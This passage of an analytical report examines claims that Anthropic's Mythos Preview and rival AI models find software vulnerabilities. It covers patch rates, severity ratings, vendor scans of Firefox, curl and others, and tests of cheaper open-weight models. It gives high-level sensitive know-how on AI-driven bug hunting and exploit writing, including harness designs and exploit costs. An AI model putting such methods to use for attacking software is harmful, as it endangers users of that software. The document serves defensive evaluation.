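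VulnCheck also questions how the true positive rate could rise as duplicates increased. Anthropic's definition counts duplicates as true positives, so they could not have lowered the rate. Under that definition, however, a model that found the same bug ten times could add ten true positives to the count.

### How many reports led to a patch

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings by May, roughly 18% by late August and about 12% by November. The August share is based on the 421 patches shown on the dashboard and the roughly 2,300 reported findings in the ledger. The share then fell because the total number of reported findings more than doubled between August and November, while patching slowed slightly, from about 100 patches a month between May and August to about 90. More than half of the reported findings were therefore less than ten weeks old when Anthropic published the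 November figures.

The share of findings patched is low only partly because some were reported recently. The 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by May 22 were more than five months old by November, well past the 90-day window. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The real figure is uncertain, since some of the 1,596 may be duplicates and some fixes are missing from the count.

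When maintainers fix a bug without an advisory, Anthropic has to use Claude to search for the patch and may miss it. It also counts only patches that landed after the bug was reported, which leaves out bugs that developers had already fixed. But a patch on the dashboard does not mean that users are safe, because many may not have installed it.

Maintainers seem to patch the serious bugs first. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. Anthropic also said that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover patched bugs, and 455 of the 530 were still unpatched, so it is too optimistic a forecast for the rest.

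At that time Anthropic had another 827 confirmed bugs in the same two severity bands that it had not yet reported. It gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were recent, its count missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was good in May but is weaker now for the older reports.

#### Why there are more identifiers than patches

By November the ledger's findings had 733 identifiers, of which 230 were CVE records and 503 were GitHub Security Advisories. The total is not a count of vulnerabilities, because one finding can have both kinds of identifier or more than one of the same kind. A FreeBSD flaw on the list has two CVE numbers, and three advisories from FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, each cover the same three findings. The total is higher than the number of patches for the same reason, and also because Anthropic counts identifiers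 whether or not a fix exists.

This count also cannot be compared with the 88 in the May version, because Anthropic then counted only patched findings that had an identifier and now counts the identifiers themselves, for all findings. The list may still be incomplete, since VulnCheck separately credits Anthropic with 442 CVE records.

### How serious the findings are

The May update gives the best test of the model's severity ratings. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical, and people had assessed 1,752 of these, mostly at the outside firms, with Anthropic's own staff assessing a few. They found that 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) were real vulnerabilities and kept the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). They judged the other 493 real vulnerabilities less serious than the model had.

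Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 existing candidates, which gives 3,873, and projected "nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This projection depends on the 4,450 unassessed candidates holding up as often as the 1,752 assessed ones. But Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious for review first, so the rest may well be weaker. If they held up only half as often, the total would be about 2,500. The projection also depends on the candidates all being different bugs, which the November correction makes harder to believe.

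The table of severity ratings in the November dashboard looks much more favourable. It covers 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm rated, and the two gave the same severity rating to 88.0% of them. Claude rated 1,430 of the findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of those (96%) in the same two bands.

The jump from 62.4% to 96% probably reflects which findings Anthropic counted more than any improvement in the ratings. The May figure covers every high- or critical-rated candidate that people had assessed, including those they rejected. The November table covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Because Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, those the firms had downgraded were less likely to be in the ledger. The May figure is therefore the better guide to the model's unfiltered output.

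Even the November table shows that Claude tends to overrate severity. The firms lowered its rating in 169 cases and raised it in 56. They agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings and reduced most of the others to high.

Maintainers were stricter still. In September Garrity compared ratings for the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two severity bands, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainer ratings usually come from published advisories, so these findings may not be typical. Anthropic attributes the gap to each project having its own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding. That is a fair explanation, but it also means users should trust the maintainer's rating over the model's.

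### What the headlines got wrong

There were 97 patches for 1,596 reports of open-source bugs of any severity, and 75 for the 530 reports of serious ones. In May, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* incorrectly described the 97 patches as fixes for more than 10,000 critical flaws in 1,000 open-source projects. The 10,000 figure is the separate Glasswing total, and Anthropic published no patch count for the Glasswing partners.

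SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, a news report on the same update, said the company believed the number of severe vulnerabilities might reach 6,200. That was the model's own count before review, and reviewers had already rejected or downgraded more than a third of the candidates they had checked. The total could exceed 6,200 only if further scans found more.

By November the most commonly cited figure was 217 fixed vulnerabilities out of 37,966. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure", and Poireault repeated the figure. Both numbers are in Anthropic's records, but comparing them makes little sense because the total includes bugs that maintainers cannot fix, since nobody has reported them. The 217 also covers only ledger entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard shows 629 patches. VulnCheck relied on the ledger again when it claimed that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months,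 a period in which the dashboard's count rose by 208.

The gap between 217 and 629 is partly Anthropic's fault. The ledger seems to list a finding as fixed only when Anthropic discloses its details, which should happen about 45 days after the patch. All 421 findings patched by August 26 should have been listed as fixed by mid-October, but in November the ledger still listed only 217 as fixed. Garrity was right that the two records did not match, and VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in June.

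The figures support Anthropic's claim that its models found thousands of real bugs in open-source software. The firms confirmed 6,009, so thousands would remain even if many were duplicates. The claim of thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities has less support. In the November table, the firms rated 1,411 findings high or critical. Other confirmed findings with those ratings may not yet be in the ledger, but the public record does not show how many.

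Readers should soon be able to check more of the evidence. On November 16 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity reports by the 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on the dashboard whether or not a fix exists.

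## Software makers that searched their own code

Anthropic's dashboard leaves out the flaws that companies found in their own products. Those searches are a good test of a model because a software maker's engineers know what the code is meant to do and have to fix any real flaws. In April and May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks reported serious flaws in their own software. The developers' first Mythos scan of curl, a free data-transfer tool installed in billions of devices, found one minor vulnerability.

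| Software maker | Model | Code searched | Findings | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Early version of Mythos Preview | Firefox | 271 (180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low) | Not published |
| Cloudflare | Mythos Preview | More than 50 code repositories | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | No figure |
| Microsoft | Several generally available models, in MDASH | Windows networking and authentication | 16 (4 critical, 12 important) | Not published for Windows |
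| Palo Alto Networks | Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5-Cyber | More than 130 products | 75, covered by 26 CVE records | About 30% |
| curl | Mythos Preview | 178,000 lines | 1 (low) | 3 of 5, plus 1 ordinary bug |

Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare all sell security products and had commercial ties to Anthropic through Project Glasswing and its free credits. Microsoft was recruiting customers for a preview of MDASH, and Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) advertises a service called Frontier AI Defense. Mozilla got early access to the model through a collaboration with Anthropic, though it was not on the company's April list of partners. The curl project received its scan free. Some of its developers sell support for curl, so they benefit when people think the code is secure.

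### Firefox

Mozilla's engineers built their own harness after Anthropic sent them the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in February. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how they first watched Opus 4.6 at work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies at once, each on a different file. The model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, so the harness can discard any it cannot reproduce. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only had to swap the model. People still had to triage the findings and fix the bugs, and more than 100 contributed code.

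Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, the rating it gives to flaws that an attacker could trigger through normal use, such as visiting a web page. It usually bases the rating on a bug's symptoms. If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort, and generally does not build an exploit to check. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but it does not show that each of the 180 bugs would let an attacker take over a computer. Most attackers would need to combine several, because Firefox confines each website to a sandbox. The lack of critical ratings is little evidence of how severe the bugs are, since Mozilla reserves that rating for bugs that are already public or under attack.

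Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into shared CVE records, so the 271 bugs do not each have their own. Three records for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs, including some that staff found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mythos Preview found roughly 300.

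Mozilla's original announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, compares the 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview to 22 security bugs that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic describes the increase as "over ten times". Much of that increase probably came from Mozilla's own work. The Opus 4.6 search lasted two weeks, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*, and Mozilla had built and tuned a much larger operation by the time of the Mythos Preview search. In Anthropic's like-for-like test on other software, Mythos Preview produced only a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6.

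Mozilla also wrote that it had seen no bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". This describes the kind of bug found, and the cost of finding such bugs could still have changed a lot. Two of the examples Mozilla published had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years without any researcher reporting them. Mozilla concludes that the remaining flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. It is plausible that the flaws are finite, but a search that keeps finding bugs doesn't show how many are left.

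Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared templates that the browser's privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had responded by locking them. The harness's logs showed that the model repeatedly tried the same kind of attack and failed.

### Cloudflare, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks

Cloudflare's totals come from Anthropic, which also says Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), gives neither the totals nor a rate. It says the company tuned its harness to report too much, then used a second agent to try to disprove each finding. The comparison with human testers presumably applies to the findings that survived. Projects in C and C++ still produced more false positives than those in languages that prevent memory errors.

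Cloudflare reports that other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos Preview when run in the same harness. They usually stopped there, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a working exploit. Cloudflare also let Mythos Preview write patches, a few of which fixed the original bug but broke something else.

The Windows flaws in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) are fewer but easier to check, because each has its own CVE record. Four are critical, and an attacker could use any of them to run code on a machine over a network. Six of the other twelve allow only denial of service, such as a crash. Microsoft presents all 16 as part of its May updates, although it had already patched two of the critical ones in April. Specialists in Windows security worked with the MDASH team, and engineers can write extensions that give the models knowledge of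 a particular component. Microsoft does not say how many candidate flaws were rejected.

Microsoft argues that "the harness does the work" and explains why a system with a single model would miss two of the flaws. It reports no run in which such a system missed them. The results show that generally available models can find critical flaws in Windows when experts build a good system around them, but not how much worse a simpler system would have done.

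Palo Alto Networks found 75 vulnerabilities in its products using three AI models, including Mythos Preview, so the total cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview alone. The company usually finds 5 to 10 a month, which is the basis for the headline of Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The increase in CVE records was smaller, from fewer than 5 to 26, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). Both increases compare the company's first full scan of more than 130 products with an ordinary month, so the rate may well fall once it has fixed the backlog.

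It is the only one of the four companies to publish a false positive rate for its own products. The rate averaged about 30%, or roughly three false alarms for every seven real findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the rate varied widely and fell as the company gave the models more information about the software. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, said that it had spent "a tremendous amount of time" on the harness. Cisco, another Glasswing partner, wrote that models make false claims at a rate that "makes unreviewed output worthless".

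The security blog flyingpenguin checked Palo Alto Networks' public list of advisories and found 23 CVE records and one bulletin rather than 26 records. The company had rated three of these 24 entries high severity, 20 medium and one low. The blog's author dismisses them as the sort of flaw that static analysis tools have found for decades. But in the same list, all three high-rated flaws have a numerical score of 9.2, which is critical on the usual scale, and 18 of the 20 medium ones score at least 7.0, which is high.

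The author's better point is about a critical flaw in the company's firewalls that was discovered because attackers were using it. Palo Alto Networks disclosed this flaw eight days before it announced its AI findings, which it said nobody was exploiting. The first known attack attempt came on April 9, two days after the company began testing Mythos Preview, so the case is weak evidence that the model missed the flaw. But it does show that "none exploited" is a poor guide to the security of the products as a whole.

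### One vulnerability in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access never arrived. Someone else ran the model on curl instead, and Stenberg received the report on May 6. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

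Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five reported vulnerabilities. Three were false positives that described limitations already explained in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability, which the team rated low severity. The report also clearly explained about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. The model was therefore fairly reliable at spotting mistakes but poor at judging which ones affected security.

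Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more, or more advanced, flaws than the AI tools that had already scanned curl. He acknowledged that curl was a single codebase and that the model might do better on others. But he said that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and that projects that did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

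### What later searches of curl found

The May scan missed many of curl's vulnerabilities. The next release, in June, came with a record 18 CVEs. AISLE (2026), a security company with a competing AI tool, says it found six of them, including the oldest security issue ever reported in curl.

On August 24 Stenberg posted that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list. AISLE then searched curl's code and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in publicising the comparison, but Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand and curl's team judged the reports.

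A more serious miss came to light in October. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that one of the flaws to be fixed in the next release was of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it was in the code in both May and August. The May report said it found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, although it listed the part of curl that contained this one among the areas covered.

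In November curl got its first results from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service. Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's developers accepted five, all as low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the reports were rejected because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg does not know which model Anthropic used, so these results cannot be compared directly with those from May.

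He has not withdrawn the "marketing" verdict in these posts, and he may reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings stay this trivial. He views AI tools in general more favourably. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe AI as "great at finding bugs" but weak at understanding their security context, which fits both Anthropic scans. The missed use-after-free supports his doubts about Mythos in particular, but it also rules out the most flattering explanation for the May result, that curl had almost nothing left to find.

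### Why Firefox and curl gave such different results

Firefox is much larger than curl, which could explain most of the difference in the number of vulnerabilities found. At curl's rate of one per 178,000 lines, it would take about 48 million lines to produce 271. But one finding is a poor basis for a rate, and curl's true rate could easily be five times as high. At that rate, ten million lines would be enough. Mozilla does not say how much of Firefox it searched. Size cannot explain the difference in severity, however. A larger program with the same kinds of flaw should have more of each kind, but Mozilla rated only 4% of its findings low, while curl's developers have rated nearly all of theirs low or medium.

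The two projects also rate flaws differently. Mozilla assumes that a memory error is exploitable, while Stenberg wants to reject reports of problems that would not hurt any real user. The curl team might have given some of Mozilla's high-severity bugs a lower rating.

The type of software also matters. A browser runs programs written by strangers while it keeps track of thousands of connected objects, and at least five of the 12 bugs that Mozilla described are use-after-free errors. Curl mainly moves data according to fixed protocols, and according to the May report, its developers limit the size of almost everything it reads. By mid-November Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026, of which only 14 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. For many of the others, a model cannot rely on a crash as proof and has to work out what curl's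 developers have promised its users. The three false positives in May came from misjudging those promises.

Stenberg points to earlier AI scans by AISLE, Zeropath and Codex Security, which had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months and left fewer easy bugs for Mythos Preview. Firefox had been through a few months of similar searches. The earlier scans must have reduced curl's total, but its next three releases fixed about 50 more vulnerabilities. Some may have been new, but many were probably already in the code that the model searched in May.

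The remaining difference is in how the searches were run. Mozilla's engineers ran theirs on many machines, improved it as they learned, and could ask questions of the people who wrote the code. An outsider scanned curl once, for an unknown length of time. According to the May report, copies of the model read the files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by reading the source again. The description does not mention running curl to test suspected flaws, the step that Mozilla says made its searches practical.

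The November scan, which came with demonstrations that triggered the flaws, identified 41 real problems in curl, about twice as many as in May, even though curl's developers had spent six months fixing others. The different search could explain the increase, but so could a newer model. Only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities, all minor. A more thorough search in May would probably have found many more bugs in curl, and perhaps the use-after-free, but there is little reason to think it would have found anything like Firefox's 180 high-severity flaws.

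## Whether cheaper or public models find the same bugs

AISLE, the company that found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan, had argued since April that nobody needs a restricted model to find flaws. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its ability to find and exploit them. If models that anyone could already use find the same flaws, the restriction hindered defenders without doing much to hinder attackers. AISLE sells a competing system that searches code with a mix of models, so it stands to gain customers if they believe the system matters more than the model.

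### Two Mythos bugs and eight small models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, tested eight small or cheap models on two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, the 17-year-old FreeBSD overflow and the 27-year-old OpenBSD error. Most of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Fort gave them only the faulty code from each program and some context, such as the fact that the FreeBSD function handles data from the network. For OpenBSD, he also hinted at the kind of arithmetic that goes wrong. Each model answered once, without using tools or running the code.

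All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, or word fragments. The OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning about numbers that overflow, and only GPT-OSS-120b worked through all of them.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test, ran six of the models three times each on both the uncorrected and corrected versions, and added the results to his article. He graded the OpenBSD results himself.

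| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |

The first column of results means little without the second, because a model that called all code vulnerable would also find the flaw three times out of three. The models wrongly flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18 attempts, usually by inventing a reason why the new check would fail. Their explanations of the original flaw were mostly right, so they understood something about the code, but half of the models could not tell the vulnerable version from the corrected one.

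Fort also used a short Java exercise in which the code looks dangerous but is harmless. Several small models solved it and many larger ones failed, which he describes as close to inverse scaling. That description overstates the result, because he first ran the exercise in May 2025 and most of the larger models that failed were old by the time he published. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6 all passed, while GPT-OSS-120b, the model that did best on his other tests, failed. The exercise does support his more modest point that success at one security task does not reliably predict success at another.

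### Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one

Fort knew where the flaws were when he chose the passages. A reader quoted in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. A real search has to find flaws in code that is nearly all harmless. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files, so a model that wrongly flagged one file in a hundred would raise about 350 false alarms.

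Fort conceded much of this in the article. He called the models' results an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search. He argued that a good harness first narrows the search, then gives the model one small passage at a time, as Anthropic's own harness partly does by ranking files. Many people who cited him left out his qualification, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with their owners' permission).

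The essay also describes an experiment by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open-weight models the whole file containing each flaw and various tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw in any trial. Most attempts still failed when Semgrep named the function to look at.

### Searching whole files and a whole kernel

AISLE's first reply was a scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A cheap model goes through every file separately, rather than choosing where to look, and then reviews each of its own findings in several sceptical rounds. It can search the rest of the code for text but cannot run anything.

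Fort tried the scanner on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file with six models, including three from the table above. Those three had originally found the flaw in nine of nine attempts and recognised the corrected code in five of nine. With the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine and recognised the corrected code in eight of nine. The extra review seems to have removed most of the false alarms and some real detections, although the models also had more code to read.

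Even the eight out of nine overstates the accuracy, because Fort counted a run as correct if it reported nothing related to this flaw, regardless of other false alarms in the same file. A test on the blog clearbluejar repeated the exercise with open-weight models on local hardware. Such alarms were the main problem there, because they made the real flaw hard to find. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the alarms from 30 to 5 and kept the real one.

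Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE manually examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including a bug in the same subsystem as the Mythos flaw, which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project's security team also began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Model use for the weekend cost less than $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests.

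This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find new bugs in a well-tested operating system without a hint about where they are. It is weaker evidence that such a model would find the Mythos flaws. Fort does not show that the FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the few dozen findings that people examined, and he does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD one. He also expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full product had found.

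For *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the security company Vidoc used stronger models that were already on general sale. It ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source harness on five of Anthropic's patched examples, three times each. People chose the file, and the model divided it into parts, 42 in the FreeBSD case. A separate copy of the model then examined each part and could read the rest of the project. Like AISLE, Vidoc sells a product for finding and fixing flaws.

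Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and also a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that would let a forged certificate pass as trusted. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. On FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library, neither model did more than find a related problem or give a partial explanation. Opus 4.6 therefore reproduced three of the five flaws when started from the right file. That is a good result, but weaker than Vidoc's title suggests. Vidoc did not publish a count of false alarms.

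Starting from the right file also saves a lot of money. Vidoc spent up to $30 per file. If examining the FreeBSD file cost $30, examining the whole kernel at the same price per line would cost about $136,000.

Vidoc's results are hard to reconcile with Semgrep's, because both companies used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD files. The most likely explanation is the harness. Vidoc's harness had a fresh copy of the model look closely at every part of the file, while Semgrep gave one general instruction. The harness cannot explain the whole difference, though, because Semgrep's models mostly failed even when given the right function. Differences in prompt wording, or in what each company accepted as a correct answer, may explain the rest.

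Others have had results closer to Vidoc's. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher reports reproducing the publicised findings and discovering new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. He too credits the harness, a workflow he built on his own open-source framework.

### New flaws in code that Mythos had searched

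Finding a flaw that nobody has reported avoids the problem of hindsight. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* relies on eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026. Three credit AISLE, and two credit Carlini of Anthropic "using Claude". The most serious of AISLE's three flaws would let an attacker on the same local network take full control of a machine. Fort also credits Anthropic with the flagship flaw from March and calls the result three to three.

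The three vulnerabilities are real and FreeBSD's team accepted them, but the tie is weak evidence of which system is better. Fort argues in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Mythos must have missed them, because an advisory names everyone who reported a flaw and these name only AISLE. But Anthropic had a long queue of findings it had not yet reported, so Mythos may have found the same flaws without being credited. OpenAI's models later found 34 more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD. When that many remain, two capable systems will mostly find different ones, and each will appear to have missed what the other found.

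AISLE has a longer record in OpenSSL, where it found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. The April release credits AISLE with five vulnerabilities. It also credits Anthropic with one of those five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Fort acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly the company searched OpenSSL.

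Curl is the best case for AISLE, because everything Mythos found there had been reported before AISLE's six bugs. In a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, its author objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months while Mythos had one attempt. Fort replied that AISLE found its six by searching the version already repaired after the Mythos scan. That answers the objection about timing, but AISLE still had the advantage of having spent months learning which reports curl's developers accept.

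None of these results came from small models alone. Fort told Axios that AISLE combines proprietary models with open-weight ones that it has trained further on its own expertise (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026). The results are evidence that a specialist company can compete with Mythos at finding flaws, which is separate from the claim about a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

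### What the Berkeley tracker counts

The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, tracks public CVE records that credit AI agents and ranks the teams behind them in eight categories. Fort wrote in June that AISLE led three: the total number of confirmed vulnerabilities, the variety of vulnerability types, and coverage of the most dangerous types on a standard list. Anthropic led one category and Google another. Fort later commented that AISLE also led Anthropic in the number of critical vulnerabilities.

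Those four categories all count or sort published records, so they do not measure how much code a team searched, how many of its reports were wrong, or how many flaws it missed. A vulnerability in OpenEMR, a medical-records program in which AISLE has 38 CVE records, counts as much as one in FreeBSD. A team also rises in the ranking by getting its findings published quickly, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage in the spring, when most of its confirmed findings were still unpatched. The order may well have changed since June, as Anthropic's CVE records increased.

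The tracker is still useful because no AI developer controls its count. VulnCheck used both the tracker and Garrity's own record of Glasswing findings for a report on the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Together they listed 1,061 vulnerabilities, The Next Web reported.

### GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview

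In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the public model with the strongest claim to match Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026) based the verdict in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Schneier, a prominent security writer, is an adviser to AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

The two models did score about the same on the institute's simulated company network. But that test measures general hacking. A model has to break into a network that nobody is defending, not find an unknown flaw in a large body of source code. A commenter on the essay adds that the institute's original results came from the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

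Mythos Preview did better in tests that more closely resembled finding bugs. XBOW had both models look for flaws in web applications from the source code alone, and Mythos Preview did substantially better. The test is private, so it is weak evidence by itself. On CyberGym, where the model already has a description of the flaw, Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead. Its lead was largest at writing exploits. By the essay's count, it gained full control using 16 to 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two at most.

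GPT-5.5 was also much cheaper to run, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes. A defender with a fixed budget could reasonably choose many searches with GPT-5.5 over a few with Mythos Preview. Schneier's title is therefore defensible as buying advice, but the tests he cited do not show that the two models find the same flaws.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free models, one of them Google's Gemini Flash 3.8. Otto covers security for the news site CyberScoop, but he has no coding experience and did not know the basic terms when he started. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations, and could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. An outside security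 company validated the flaw within 24 hours, and it has a CVE number.

Otto had asked Gemini to help him choose a target. He ruled out abandoned software, where a bug would hardly matter, and Linux, which thousands of experts already examine. Gemini steered him towards plugins, where more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) lists a flaw of the same class in this plugin, published in July with a severity score of 8.8.

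The case shows that free models can guide a beginner to an accepted report, including in choosing where to look. But it is one success, and it doesn't show how many beginners try and find nothing. It also doesn't show whether free models could do the same for software like OpenBSD or Firefox, which Otto avoided.

Finding bugs in harder targets has so far involved experts. In July, the researcher Kues used an off-the-shelf GPT model to find flaws in WordPress's core, which runs on every WordPress site, and to build a working exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* quotes him as saying that no researcher could have done this in 10 hours without AI, though he does not say that a beginner could have done it with AI.

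### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can withdraw a model like GPT-5.5 or refuse certain customers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was therefore roughly level with the best closed models of March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

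Two government bodies got similar results for the previous version, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw in all of Vidoc's runs, but considered it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

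These are averages over many kinds of test, and Epoch AI's index draws mostly on exploit benchmarks. The gap may be smaller for finding flaws, where models have been converging faster. Open-weight models can now also write exploits. An October 29 Epoch AI report describes how GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but not yet in a release.

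This progress means that restricting a closed model can only delay access to similar capabilities. But six months is long enough to fix a great many flaws, provided that somebody reports them and maintainers have time. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June by the security newsletter Risky Business, therefore goes too far in arguing that the progress had settled the dispute over restricting Mythos.

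### The model, the harness and the people

The model's effect is clearest when different models run in the same harness. In Vidoc's harness, Opus 4.6 always found the OpenBSD flaw and GPT-5.4 never did. In AISLE's scanner, GPT-5.4 found an OpenSSL flaw in three of three runs, while its nano version found it in one. Models now differ little in finding straightforward buffer overflows but more in finding subtle flaws, and in the spring they differed most in writing exploits.

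Fort's argument that many cheap searches can replace one expensive one applies only when the model recognises a flaw some of the time. If the model cannot follow the reasoning at all, even a thousand runs will produce mainly false alarms.

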